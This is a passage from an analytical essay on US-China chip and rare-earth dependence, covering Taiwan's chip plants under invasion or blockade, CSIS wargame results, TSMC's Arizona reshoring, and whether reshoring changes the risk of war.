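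Mutual chokepoints have therefore limited how far each side goes, but have not stopped either from adding new restrictions. They also give each side a reason to end its dependence, so the restraint could be temporary. Suppose each country would lose 50 units a year from a full cut-off today, and substitutes shrink that annual loss by 10 units each year for the United States but only 5 for China. After five years, the United States would lose nothing from a mineral ban, while China would still lose 25 units a year from a chip ban. Chinese leaders who foresaw this would have a reason to make their demands early, while a mineral ban could still hurt the United States.

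This is a milder version of the reasoning behind preventive war. But using the threat early speeds up the rival's search for substitutes. It is also unclear which side will end its dependence first. China may match leading-edge chip production in the early 2030s, while its rivals could replace Chinese gallium before then but would still need Chinese magnets in 2035. If dependence falls at a similar pace on both sides, neither has much reason to use the threat early.

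### Could a shortage lead a buyer to use force?

The United States and Japan could not seize this supply in working order. The refineries are in China, which has nuclear weapons, and capturing ore elsewhere would not help a country that can't refine it. Weakly defended deposits could still attract political pressure. The Trump administration has discussed rare earths in connection with Greenland, but CSIS notes that ice and poor infrastructure make Greenland's deposits hard to exploit. American companies have found it easier to buy mines, as USA Rare Earth plans to do in Brazil for $2.8 billion.

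Buyers don't seem to count on Chinese supply. The Pentagon has told its contractors to stop using Chinese rare earths and magnets by January 1, 2027, a deadline that CSIS doubts they can meet. China's ban on sales to American military users already gives contractors good reason to look elsewhere. Civilian buyers have better prospects, but they can't plan beyond the next extension or license.

A cut-off of these minerals takes effect slowly, like a cut-off of chips and unlike a cut-off of oil. A missile or jet engine that already contains its magnets and coatings keeps working until it needs repair or replacement, so the shortage mainly reduces how many new ones factories can build. This makes force less tempting than the substitution times, from a few years for gallium to more than a decade for magnets, might suggest.

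The United States can retaliate by restricting exports of chips, design software and aircraft engines, or by imposing tariffs, all of which would harm it less than fighting. Japan has fewer ways to retaliate on its own. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Japan was months from running out of yttrium and had asked Washington to put pressure on Beijing. Japan has otherwise continued to invest in foreign mines and refineries, much as it has since China restricted its supply in 2010. These investments include $250 million in Lynas.

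The risk would be greater if a war had already started for another reason. CSIS thinks China would very likely cut off rare earths to the United States and its allies in an escalating conflict over Taiwan. American arms makers would then have to replace munitions using whatever rare earths they had in stock, after the war in Iran had already depleted the supply of finished weapons. This gives Washington a reason to avoid such a war until its own refineries are running, but it could also lead Beijing to think its advantage will not last.

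## Taiwan's chip plants in a war or blockade

A war over Taiwan could cut off supplies of rare earths from China and most of the world's leading-edge chips at the same time. Analysts disagree about whether Taiwan's chip plants make such a war more or less likely. Some think the plants protect Taiwan, because so many countries would suffer if production stopped. Others say China might want to capture them. The plants could also become a target, since the United States now depends on the most advanced ones much more than China does.

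Evidence for one of these claims can count against another. For example, if the plants would stop working under Chinese control, China would have little reason to seize them for their chips, but it could still hurt the United States by cutting off the supply.

### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison popularized the term "silicon shield" in a 2001 book. He argued that the world relied so heavily on Taiwan's electronics that the United States would protect the island, much as it had protected Persian Gulf oil ten years earlier. Another version of the argument is that China won't attack because its own factories need Taiwan's chips.

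The argument that China's dependence on Taiwan's chips protects the island has become weaker. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) called TSMC China's most important chip supplier, and Chinese plants made only 6 percent of the semiconductors that China used in 2020. American rules have since stopped TSMC from making advanced chips for most Chinese designers. Meanwhile, American dependence on Taiwan has grown. Nvidia's new AI platform, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 supply-chain partners there, according to Sherry Hsiao's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. If advanced chips still protect Taiwan, it is mainly because the United States might fight for them.

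In a Foreign Affairs article on November 3, 2026, Taiwan's Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung argued that to stay ahead of China, the United States needs Taiwan at every layer of the AI industry, from energy and chips to applications. He called Taiwan an "indispensable" partner and rejected President Trump's frequent charge that it took the chip industry from America. The State Department responded with praise for Taiwan's democracy, its trade and TSMC's investment in Arizona (Voice of America, 2026), but did not promise to defend the island.

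Goldstein (2026), in *Don’t let Taiwan’s silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, worries that Taiwan's argument may persuade Americans. He thinks TSMC's investment in the United States may come to look like a bribe, and that protecting its plants in Taiwan cannot justify a war with a nuclear-armed China. The earlier numerical example gives him some support, because in it a state that had lost its whole supply should fight only if it expected to get more than about 72 percent of the input in working order. If the United States fought an invasion, the war would take place around the plants, and few of them might be running at the end.

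A threat to fight could still protect the plants if China believed it. Lin's argument is therefore stronger as a reason to deter an attack than as a reason to go to war after deterrence has failed. But China may recognize this and doubt the threat.

Chips cannot have been the only thing that kept the peace. President Truman sent the US Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait in 1950, 37 years before TSMC was founded. In *Understanding the Deterrence Gap in the Taiwan Strait*, McKinney and Harris (2024) argue that Beijing used to have more than one sufficient reason not to use force, including its inability to conquer the island quickly.

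### Would a captured plant keep working?

A chip plant's value comes from a process that needs constant help from abroad, whereas the oil fields that Japan captured held a resource in the ground.

The machines are the hardest part of a fab to keep running. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines need spare parts, software and regular service from the company's own specialists, and American and Japanese companies supply much of the other equipment. All these companies would probably stop helping after an invasion, by choice or on their governments' orders. Fabs also use up specialized chemicals such as photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the circuit pattern. Japanese companies make most of it, and it doesn't keep long enough for a fab to store several years' supply.

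TSMC's engineers know how to adjust hundreds of production steps so that most of the chips work. Some would flee, and those who stayed could work badly on purpose. McKinney and Harris suggest that the United States and its allies announce plans to take in these engineers.

Finding customers would be a smaller problem. Nvidia, AMD and Apple would presumably stop sending designs, but Huawei and other Chinese companies would be glad to take their place.

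Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force, because its plants depend on daily contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. He had an interest in discouraging an attack, but his claim fits what is known about the plants' machines and materials.

China would still gain something, because its engineers have years of experience with older equipment and might restart some of the less advanced lines. They could also take apart the newest machines, which could speed up China's lithography program. These gains seem far too small to justify a war, and China would be fighting the United States or facing its sanctions while it pursued them.

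Chinese policy doesn't suggest that Beijing is counting on the plants either. Hsiao reports that regulators are considering a rule to keep Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance and other Chinese companies from using foreign fabs, including TSMC's, for their advanced chips. She points out that a government that wanted to seize those fabs for its AI industry would have little reason to reduce that industry's reliance on them.

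### A threat to disable the plants

McKinney and Harris propose that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invades. They doubt that the United States can still deter China by threatening to defeat an invasion, so they want even a successful one to do China more harm than good. China's high-tech companies would lose their main supplier during the war, and the economic damage would last for years afterward.

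The plan also includes economic sanctions, preparations for a long resistance, and possible missile strikes on chip plants in mainland China. In return for peace, Washington would assure Beijing that it does not support Taiwanese independence. In 1975 Mao told Henry Kissinger that he wouldn't want Taiwan back yet because it was "not wantable", and McKinney and Harris hope to make Beijing see Taiwan that way again.

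McKinney and Harris recognize that China may not believe the threat to destroy the plants. Once an invasion had succeeded, destroying them would impoverish the Taiwanese without making them free, so Chinese leaders could expect Taiwan to back down at the last minute. McKinney and Harris suggest a public pledge or an automatic mechanism. The automatic mechanism would be more convincing, but a false alarm could trigger it and destroy the world's most important chip plants in peacetime.

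The precedent cited for threatening to destroy Taiwan's chip plants is Sweden, which threatened during the Second World War to wreck its iron mines if Germany invaded. Germany never invaded, but Sweden also sold it ore for most of the war, so German leaders could get the iron without invading. China can no longer get advanced chips from Taiwan even if it leaves the island alone, so a threat to destroy the plants is less effective than it would have been in 2021.

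Eric Chan of the US Air Force objected on different grounds. He argued that any war over Taiwan would damage China's economy so badly that losing the chip plants would add little. He would rather threaten to destroy the invasion force and then the rest of China's military. Cliff (2022), in *Broken Nest*, a podcast on the debate, agrees with Chan about the economics. China was selling more than $600 billion of goods a year to the United States and Japan, and a war would probably end that trade. But Cliff considers Chan's alternative dangerously escalatory. He wants the United States to focus on being able to stop an invasion, which he thinks it can still do without an all-out arms race.

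The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that Taiwan's armed forces need advanced chips for their own missiles. It recommends a chip embargo on China instead of destroying the fabs. Governments can lift an embargo as part of a settlement, whereas a destroyed fab would take years to rebuild. However, an embargo deters an invasion only if the embargo hasn't started yet. The United States has already imposed much of one, so it has less left to threaten.

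If a captured fab would stop anyway, the threat to destroy it may also be unnecessary. ASML and the other suppliers could produce nearly the same result by withdrawing their staff and parts. A threat to do that is easier to believe, because Taiwan would not have to ruin its own industry.

### How a blockade differs from an invasion

Jacob Heim, a researcher at the policy research organization RAND, compared an invasion of Taiwan with a blockade in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025). An invasion force is most vulnerable while crossing the sea, he said, so both sides would be under intense pressure to act fast. In a blockade, China could be patient and would not risk losing its army at the start. But it would win only if Taiwan gave in, and nobody knows how long Taiwan would hold out.

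At the same event, Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, distinguished a blockade, which is an act of war, from a quarantine. Since China claims Taiwan as its territory, it could describe a quarantine as enforcing its own laws. Swift said such laws might cover chipmaking and chip exports, among other things.

His remark suggests how China could profit from the fabs without running them, which seems more plausible than profiting from a captured plant. If Chinese officials decided which cargo could leave Taiwan, they could demand that TSMC serve Chinese customers or stop serving American ones. The engineers would still be at work, and foreign suppliers would not have to deal with an occupying army. Washington could order those suppliers to stop supplying TSMC, but that would also cut off America's own chips.

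CSIS simulated blockades of Taiwan in 26 war games set in 2028. In most games, the organizers fixed how far each side would escalate. China's options ranged from boarding ships with its coast guard to attacking American forces and Japan. Taiwan might act alone, or the United States might escort ships or strike the Chinese mainland. In five other games, the teams chose how far to escalate. Players made decisions week by week for up to 20 weeks. After each turn, models calculated how many merchant ships would sail, how many would get through, and how much electricity Taiwan could generate with the cargo that arrived.

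CSIS had earlier run a game about an invasion in 2026. Each turn covered 3.5 days, and most games lasted three to four weeks, according to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank that favors a hard line on China, and a Taiwanese partner held a third exercise in Taipei in the summer of 2025. That exercise, described in FDD's *Power Under Pressure* (2025), looked at how China might move from diplomatic and economic pressure to a quarantine of Taiwan's energy imports.

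| Exercise | Time covered | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS invasion game | 3 to 4 weeks | In most runs the invasion failed, with heavy losses on all sides |
| CSIS blockade games | Up to 20 weeks | Taiwan could not hold out alone, and escalation was hard to control |
| FDD energy quarantine | Weeks | Electricity could fall by half, forcing a choice between users |

Fuel matters most in a blockade because Taiwan imports nearly all of its energy. Natural gas supplies about half of its power and coal about 30 percent. Gas would run out first, since Taiwan normally stores less than two weeks' supply. CSIS calculated that if no ships got through, coal would be gone by week nine and electricity production would fall to 20 percent of normal, enough only for emergency services. Oil would last until week 26, and food would not be a problem in that period.

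The fabs would have to stop well before hospitals did. FDD's researchers expect leaders to have to choose between hospitals and chipmakers, Fox News reported. Losing power without warning also ruins many of the wafers a fab has in production, and the fab can take weeks to return to normal.

Preparation could make a large difference to Taiwan's electricity supply. CSIS projected that if Taiwan had built up its stocks, electricity would still be at 80 percent in week eight. If it had instead moved further from coal and nuclear power toward renewables and gas, electricity would have fallen to 20 percent by then. Taiwan closed its last nuclear plant in May 2025, shortly before CSIS published these results. Reopening it is one way Taiwan could reduce its need for imported fuel, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan’s electricity, war game warns* (2025).

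One wargame suggests that breaking a blockade of Taiwan could cause heavy losses on both sides. China attacked ships near Taiwan, and American and Taiwanese forces escorted convoys from Japan. Taiwan's electricity dropped to 35 percent of its peacetime level but recovered fully by the end of the game's 20 weeks. By then the United States and Taiwan had lost more than a hundred merchant ships, dozens of warships and hundreds of aircraft. China's losses were comparable, and thousands of people had been killed or wounded.

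Cancian and Heginbotham conclude in *Lights Out?* that a blockade would expose Beijing to significant losses and risks. Heginbotham observed that in the blockade games all the teams often looked for a way out, even when they didn't think they were losing. In invasion games, at least one side usually thought it was winning and pressed on. But the two kinds of conflict are connected. When Heim played on the Chinese team, the players were bolder in the blockade if they believed they could invade if it failed.

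Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors a more restrained foreign policy, told the same panel that the United States should keep its forces out. She thinks a blockade would threaten American interests even less than an invasion, because ships could still reach Japan and South Korea and the United States could invest in other sources of chips. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute replied that the larger danger was letting China redraw borders without punishment.

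For chips, Kavanagh's ranking seems backwards. An invasion would probably ruin the plants whatever the United States did, while a blockade would leave them intact but short of fuel. Ending the blockade could restore most of the supply. American leaders who cared only about chips would therefore have a better reason to use force against a blockade than against an invasion, though the CSIS game shows how heavy the losses might be.

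### What losing the chips would cost

The best-known estimate comes from a confidential study that the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, commissioned in 2022. Jacobs reports in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that the study projected an 11 percent fall in US output if Taiwan's chips stopped coming. That was almost $3 trillion a year at the economy's size then. Press reports put the fall in China's output at 16 percent.

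The study's main assumption is a complete loss of supply. It is unclear how long the loss lasts, how much companies draw on stockpiles, or how fast other fabs expand, and outsiders can't check the method. The figure is plausible as a warning about the first year, when car, machinery and phone factories might be short of parts. It is less informative about later years, and it predates most of the restrictions on China and the recent surge in AI investment.

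Other estimates describe a wider war, in which chips are only one source of loss. According to Taipei Times (2023), the Economist Intelligence Unit assumed that China, Taiwan, the United States and America's regional allies would all fight. The unit expected Japan, South Korea and the Philippines to suffer the worst semiconductor shock, though it considered a direct Chinese assault "very unlikely". The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) gives no figure in its annual threat assessment, but it expects costly disruption to technology supply chains even if the United States stays out. It expects a long war between the United States and China to bring unprecedented economic costs to both.

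### Has the loss become cheaper for Beijing?

The export controls have reduced what China would lose if the plants stopped. In the earlier example, a war of denial became worthwhile when the attacker valued harm to its rival at more than 86 units, and a complete cut-off lowered that threshold to 26. China still buys older chips from Taiwan, so its threshold falls between the two. If the banned chips account for half of its former gains from the trade, the threshold is 56.

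A halt at TSMC would also do more harm to America than before. In 2022 it would have hurt both countries' AI industries, but now it would hurt America's far more than China's. If AI comes to decide military strength, Chinese leaders may value that harm very highly. Both changes make cutting off America's chips more attractive to China than it was when the export controls began.

But the example assumes that fighting costs only 10 units. If a war over Taiwan cost 40, the threshold would be back at 86 and the effect of the export controls would disappear. Chan's argument applies here too. If losing the chip plants would add little to the cost of a war, sparing China part of that loss does little to encourage one. Anyone who thinks the export controls have seriously weakened deterrence should also expect McKinney and Harris's threat to have been fairly effective in 2021.

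By attacking the plants, China would also destroy the leading industry of a territory it claims and hopes to govern. A blockade avoids this because it can stop chip shipments and later let them resume, which would give Beijing something to offer in negotiations. So if China ever wants to deny Taiwan's chips to the United States, a blockade or quarantine looks more likely than an attack on the plants.

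### What Beijing wants from Taiwan

China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the chip industry. Hsiao argues that the AI race has changed the island's importance less for Beijing than for Washington, because Xi Jinping has tied his legacy to bringing it under Communist Party rule. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between their countries and warned him that mishandling it could lead to conflict.

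In 2022, Cliff dismissed the material benefits of unification because China already had nearly all of them through trade, investment and travel. He considered unification's remaining value almost entirely symbolic. Advanced chips are now an exception, but conquest would be a poor way to get them. Cliff also warns against treating China as a single person who weighs gains and losses. If its leaders thought they were about to lose Taiwan forever, they might endure almost any harm to keep it, because their hold on power could depend on doing so.

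Beijing's interest in doing without TSMC is harder to interpret. Hsiao convincingly treats it as evidence that China doesn't want the fabs as a prize, but a government that expected a war to halt production at the fabs would prepare in the same way. The simplest explanation is that China is reacting to American controls that have made TSMC an unreliable supplier, which it would have reason to do whether or not it was planning a war.

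In March 2026 the US intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timetable for unification. The agencies also judged that Chinese officials prefer to avoid force and know that an invasion would be extremely difficult and could easily fail. They list some of the factors China would consider before using force, including the readiness of its military, Taiwan's politics, and whether the United States would intervene. The list does not include chips, though the agencies do report that China believes the United States is trying to use Taiwan to undermine China's rise.

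A few months earlier, the Pentagon had said that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027, according to Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because a government can want an army ready by a certain date without having decided to use it.

Some critics think the agencies are too relaxed. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that they understate China's strategy toward Taiwan. The Washington Times (2026) objects that the assessment plays down military drills that an American commander has called rehearsals for an invasion. It also quotes a retired naval intelligence officer who blames analysts committed to good relations with Beijing, but his accusation is little evidence of what Beijing intends. The critics are right that plans can change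 quickly and that the assessment covers only current ones. The assessment also does not rule out a blockade.

### China and the United States as buyers

Two buyers have a stake in the plants, and the four questions have different answers for each.

| Question | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Could it get the plants' output by force? | Hardly by invasion, perhaps partly by controlling exports | Perhaps by breaking a blockade, hardly by fighting off an invasion |
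| Does it expect supply to continue? | Older chips yes, advanced ones only with American approval | Yes, as long as China doesn't attack |
| How long is the substitution time? | Until the early 2030s for leading-edge chips in volume | Years, even with new fabs under construction |
| Can it retaliate without force? | Yes, with minerals and trade restrictions | Yes, with sanctions and limits on technology |

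China is more likely to fight over Taiwan for political reasons than for the chip plants, but the plants could still influence when and how it used force. Halting their production would harm the United States most before fabs and packaging plants elsewhere can replace them, and by then China may also need less from Taiwan. A Chinese leader who had already decided to act might take that into account, but it would matter little to an undecided leader compared with the risk of losing a war.

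## Moving leading-edge chipmaking out of Taiwan

The United States is trying to reduce its dependence on Taiwan's chip plants. It has used subsidies, tariffs and direct pressure on companies to bring new plants to Arizona and Texas, a policy often called reshoring. The new plants will take years to replace much of Taiwan's output, and analysts disagree about whether reshoring will make a war over Taiwan less likely.

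### How much of the world's chips Taiwan makes

Public claims about Taiwan's share of chipmaking often mix different measures. Taiwan has a little under a fifth of the world's manufacturing capacity for chips of every kind, including the cheap ones in cars and washing machines, according to a 2024 study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. TSMC's share of 72.5 percent is much higher because it covers only contract chipmaking, which leaves out companies that make chips of their own design.

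The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) gives Taiwan a share of about 90 percent in the advanced logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) that AI needs. The 2024 study gave 69 percent for 2022, but it counted every process below 10 nanometers, including some that are no longer leading-edge. Taiwan's share is probably highest in advanced packaging for AI, since TSMC packages nearly all the leading accelerators there.

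These shares are changing slowly because TSMC is also expanding at home. In October 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, described plans for 13 new fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). Jacobs reports that current projects should raise American chip capacity about 50 percent by 2030, but the country would still make only about 10 percent of the world's chips.

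### TSMC's plants in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 as a $12 billion project. It has enlarged the plan several times since, most recently by $100 billion in July 2026. The total is now $265 billion, which is supposed to pay for 12 fabs and packaging plants, according to the Commerce Department's NIST (2026). Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure* (2026) reported that President Trump put the figure at $365 billion at a groundbreaking on December 4, but that TSMC said it was still $265 billion.

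Neither figure shows how many chips the United States will be able to make in a given year. TSMC set no dates for the plants it added in July and said demand would determine the pace, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (2026). The earlier fabs have firmer schedules. The table combines dates from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (2026) and the Taiwanese investment weekly 先探投資週刊 (2026). A smaller number in a process name means a newer process.

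| Arizona fab | Process | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nanometers | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nanometers | Built, with volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nanometers or newer | Equipment due in September 2027, output in 2028 at the earliest |
| Fourth | 2 nanometers or newer | Site preparation under way by July |
| Fifth | 2 nanometers or newer | Construction began in December |

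TSMC has become faster at building abroad. Its first Arizona fab took up to three years, but a new overseas plant now takes four or five quarters, according to Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026). Focus Taiwan (2026) reported that American customers also pressed for earlier deliveries, and that in January TSMC brought the second fab's volume production forward from 2028.

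Chips still cost more to make in Arizona than in Taiwan. NOWnews (2026) reports that overseas fabs are taking nearly 2 percentage points off TSMC's gross margin in 2026 and will later take 3 to 4. TSMC can afford this because its margin is about 66 percent. Customers also pay part of the cost. AMD's chief executive said in 2025 that the company's Arizona chips would cost 5 to 20 percent more than those from Taiwan. The US government has awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans, according to Boursorama's *Trump va donner le coup d'envoi des travaux d'extension de TSMC*. For the United States as a whole, these sums are small compared with the estimated $3 trillion a year that losing Taiwan's chips could cost.

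AI chips made in Arizona still depend on Taiwan for advanced packaging. Nvidia's first AI wafer from the Phoenix plant had to be sent there to be packaged, as Jacobs notes. TSMC is building a packaging plant in Arizona, according to *TSMC Posts Results, Invests $100B More In Arizona* (Lapedus, 2026). Amkor, an American packaging company, is building another nearby and expects to start production in 2028. But in December 2026 the industry was still waiting for TSMC to say when it would bring its main AI packaging method to Arizona, according to *台積電美國新廠4日擴建典禮倒數 業界四大預測一次看* (聯合新聞網, 2026).

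Moving production to Arizona doesn't end dependence on China. Observer reports that TSMC has begun talking to suppliers about equipment with fewer rare-earth components, in case Chinese export controls disrupt deliveries.

### Other plants outside Taiwan

Samsung is spending about $45 billion on two factories in Taylor, Texas, where Tesla is its first major customer. Intel makes leading-edge processors in Arizona, mostly for its own products, and has struggled to attract outside customers. In 2025 the US government agreed to take a 9.9 percent stake in Intel for $8.9 billion, partly to keep an American company at the leading edge. Both companies provide some insurance against losing TSMC, but they can't quickly take over its orders. A designer has to redo much of a chip's layout for another company's process, which can take a year or more.

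TSMC plans to make 3-nanometer chips at its second fab in Japan from 2028. Rapidus, a Japanese company with heavy government support, aims to begin 2-nanometer production in 2027, though it has never made chips in volume. Plants in Japan would be safer than those in Taiwan, but a war over Taiwan might still reach them.

TSMC also has plans for a $22.6 billion fab in Brazos County, Texas, but it has told officials there that its decision depends on property-tax relief. It is discussing Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip complex in the same state. Musk hopes to start volume production there in the second half of 2028 but admits the date is very uncertain. TSMC insists on operating any plant it uses, while Musk wants Terafab to operate its own.

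### The January 2026 agreement and the 40 percent goal

The United States and Taiwan signed a trade agreement in January 2026 that links tariffs to investment. Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government promised another $250 billion in credit guarantees. Reuters' *TSMC's Arizona Plants Make Cutting-Edge Chips for Apple, Nvidia* (2026) notes that the investment total includes $100 billion that TSMC had already committed in 2025.

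The United States agreed to cap its tariffs on most Taiwanese goods at 15 percent. Chips get separate terms under Section 232, a law that allows tariffs on national-security grounds. *US Aims to Revitalize Domestic Semiconductor Sector Via Trade Deal With Taiwan* (Edwards, 2026) explains that a Taiwanese company building an American fab can import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying these tariffs. Once the fab is complete, the limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity.

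For example, a company with an American fab that makes 100,000 wafers a year could import another 150,000 without paying the tariffs. The fab would then supply 40 percent of the 250,000 wafers the company sells in the United States. That share matches one version of a goal set by the Trump administration, so the quota may be a way to enforce it.

Officials and commentators have described the 40 percent goal in different ways. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* defines it as meeting 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips from domestic plants by the end of Trump's term. Jacobs describes it as moving 40 percent of Taiwan's chip manufacturing to the United States. The second version is probably much more ambitious. Suppose the world uses 100 leading-edge chips, Taiwan makes 90 of them, and American customers buy 60. American plants would have to make 24 chips to meet 40 percent of American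 demand, but 36 to replace 40 percent of Taiwan's production. Taiwan's government has called a 40 percent shift "impossible".

Taiwan has also endorsed the principles of the Pax Silica partnership in a joint statement with Washington. Pax Silica had 14 signatories in April 2026, by the Stimson Center's count, which includes the Netherlands. By November it had 25, but Taiwan was still a "Non-Signatory Participant", Voice of America reported. The partnership could help American fabs get machines and materials from other members, but it doesn't commit anyone to defend Taiwan.

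### Taiwan's two-generation rule

Taiwan's government wants to keep the newest processes at home. In November 2025, officials said chipmakers could use a process abroad only if it was at least two generations behind the best one in Taiwan. TSMC has recently taken about five years to advance two generations, so the rule could leave American plants about that far behind.

The rule's strictness depends on what Taiwan counts as a generation. TSMC began volume production of 2-nanometer chips in Taiwan in late 2025. Its 4-nanometer process in Arizona belongs to the 5-nanometer generation, two behind. Its 3-nanometer production there in 2027 would comply only if Taiwan counts A16, a process due to be ready for production in late 2026, as a new generation. Even then, 2-nanometer production in Arizona would probably not comply until TSMC was also making chips in Taiwan with A14, which it plans to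 produce in volume in 2028.

The rule currently affects AI chips less than phone chips. Apple is usually the first to use TSMC's newest process, while Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a 4-nanometer process and its newer Rubin chips use a 3-nanometer one. That could change, since TSMC designed its A16 process for AI accelerators and other high-performance chips. If Nvidia adopted A16 early, its best chips would again come only from Taiwan.

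### How much AI demand could the United States meet without Taiwan?

The capacity figures above allow a rough estimate of how much American demand for AI chips plants outside Taiwan could meet. It assumes that AI companies buy the same share of those plants' advanced processors as they do of the world's, and that American buyers take all of the resulting AI chips. Epoch AI puts the American share of AI compute at 72 percent, so if plants outside Taiwan make a share *s* of the world's advanced processors, they could meet *s*/0.72 of American demand.

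For 2026, *s* is about 10 percent, because Taiwan makes about 90 percent of leading-edge chips. Hartware reports that plants outside Taiwan could have about 20 percent of TSMC's total capacity by 2028, and that the United States could have about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity for 2 nanometers and below by 2030. The packaging shares in the table are guesses.

| Year | Advanced processors made outside Taiwan | Share of US AI demand they could meet | Share of these packaged outside Taiwan | US AI demand met with finished chips |
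|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 percent | 14 percent | Almost none | Close to zero |
| 2028 | 20 percent | 28 percent | A quarter | 7 percent |
| 2030 | 30 percent | 42 percent | Half | 21 percent |

The 2028 figure is probably too high, because TSMC's overseas capacity includes older processes. The 2030 figure could be too high or too low. Wei first gave the 30 percent estimate in 2025 and said only that it would apply "after completion", according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Silicon supplier TSMC to speed up construction of American chip plants* (2025). TSMC then planned six Arizona fabs, and it has since added more there and in Taiwan. The 2024 study of chip capacity projected that the United States would have 28 percent of the world's advanced logic capacity by 2032, which suggests that 2030 may be too early.

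In an emergency, Washington could direct the fabs to make AI chips first. The Arizona fab makes 100 million chips a year for Apple, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). If each is about 100 square millimeters, a typical size for a phone processor, they take up about 170,000 wafers. The same wafers could hold about 10 million of the large dies (pieces of silicon) that Nvidia uses, enough for 5 million accelerators at two each, before allowing for defects. American companies planned to deploy more than 14 million AI processors in 2025, so one existing fab might make a large fraction of what they need.

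This estimate is optimistic, since some of Apple's chips are smaller and switching a fab to new products takes months. But it suggests that packaging would limit supply more than fabrication would. Without Taiwan, most of those dies would sit unpackaged in storage. For the next few years, opening a packaging plant in Arizona early would probably do more for America's supply of AI chips in a crisis than building another fab.

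### Does reshoring make a war less likely?

One argument for reshoring is that it gives China less to gain by cutting off Taiwan's chips. In the earlier example, if export controls had removed half of China's own gains from the trade, a war of denial was worthwhile if China valued the harm to the United States at more than 56. Suppose China values that harm at 70 today, and the value falls in proportion to American dependence on Taiwan. By 2030, when plants elsewhere could meet about a fifth of American demand with finished chips, the value would be about 55 and the attack would no longer be worthwhile.

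But the United States might also become less willing to defend Taiwan. A Stimson Center commentary criticizes some prominent Americans for openly saying that Taiwan's fate won't matter once enough chip production has moved. Such talk unsettles people in Taiwan and helps politicians there who argue that Washington can't be trusted.

Ketagalan Media (2026) argues more generally that economic leverage declines when it pushes customers to find alternatives. At the start of the American Civil War, the South produced about three quarters of the world's cotton and expected Britain and France to intervene to protect their supply. Britain and France instead turned to stockpiles and to cotton from Egypt and India, which caused great hardship for mill workers. Russia's cuts in gas supplies to Europe in 2022 had a similar result. The comparison is imperfect because Taiwan isn't withholding anything and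 a fab is much harder to replace than a cotton field.

The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* predicts that shared investment in AI will give the United States a stronger interest in Taiwan's security. This seems likely for the next few years, since American companies will still rely on the island for most of their advanced chips. The United States also had an interest in Taiwan before TSMC existed, so that interest would probably survive if American companies came to depend on the island somewhat less. It is harder to say what would happen if Arizona could supply almost all of their advanced chips.

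Third, Beijing may act before American dependence ends. If the harm is worth 70 to China now and 55 in 2030, a leader who wants to use that advantage has a reason to attack early, but only if the war cost is low. At the higher war cost of 40 considered earlier, the threshold is 86, which is above both values, so China would have no reason to attack now or later.

The second and third arguments also suggest opposite timing for an attack. If reshoring will make America less willing to fight, Beijing should wait until it has happened. Suppose China values control of Taiwan at 100 and American withdrawal would raise its chance of conquering the island from 60 to 80 percent. Waiting would add 20 to the expected value of a war, more than the 15 China would lose because a cut-off would do less harm. China also has reason to wait because it expects to make more of its own leading-edge chips by the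 early 2030s. People who think reshoring will both lead the United States to abandon Taiwan and provoke an early attack need to explain why Beijing would not wait.

Several kinds of evidence could help settle the dispute:

- If reshoring lowers the stakes, estimates of the damage from a cut-off should fall as Arizona's output rises. War games could test this directly by giving the United States different amounts of domestic capacity and comparing how far the players escalate.
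- If it weakens the American commitment, arms sales, military deployments and support in Congress should decline as the new plants open, after allowing for changes of president. Officials who now defend Taiwan mainly because of its chips would be the first to lose interest.
- If it gives Beijing a reason to act early, Chinese leaders or military planners should be discussing the American timetable, and preparations should speed up when TSMC brings a date forward. They should pay particular attention to packaging, since it is likely to keep the United States dependent for longer.

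There is little public evidence of this kind yet. In March 2026, US intelligence agencies assessed that China had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, which counts somewhat against the early-attack argument. But that assessment came before TSMC's July expansion, and leaders in Beijing could be watching the timetable without saying so. For now, the argument that reshoring will lower the stakes seems the most convincing, though the effect will probably be small before 2030.

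### The United States as the dependent buyer

The United States has little reason to use force to get chips from Taiwan, because TSMC wants to sell to it and is willing to build plants in the United States. The main exception is a blockade of Taiwan, which the United States might be able to break by force.

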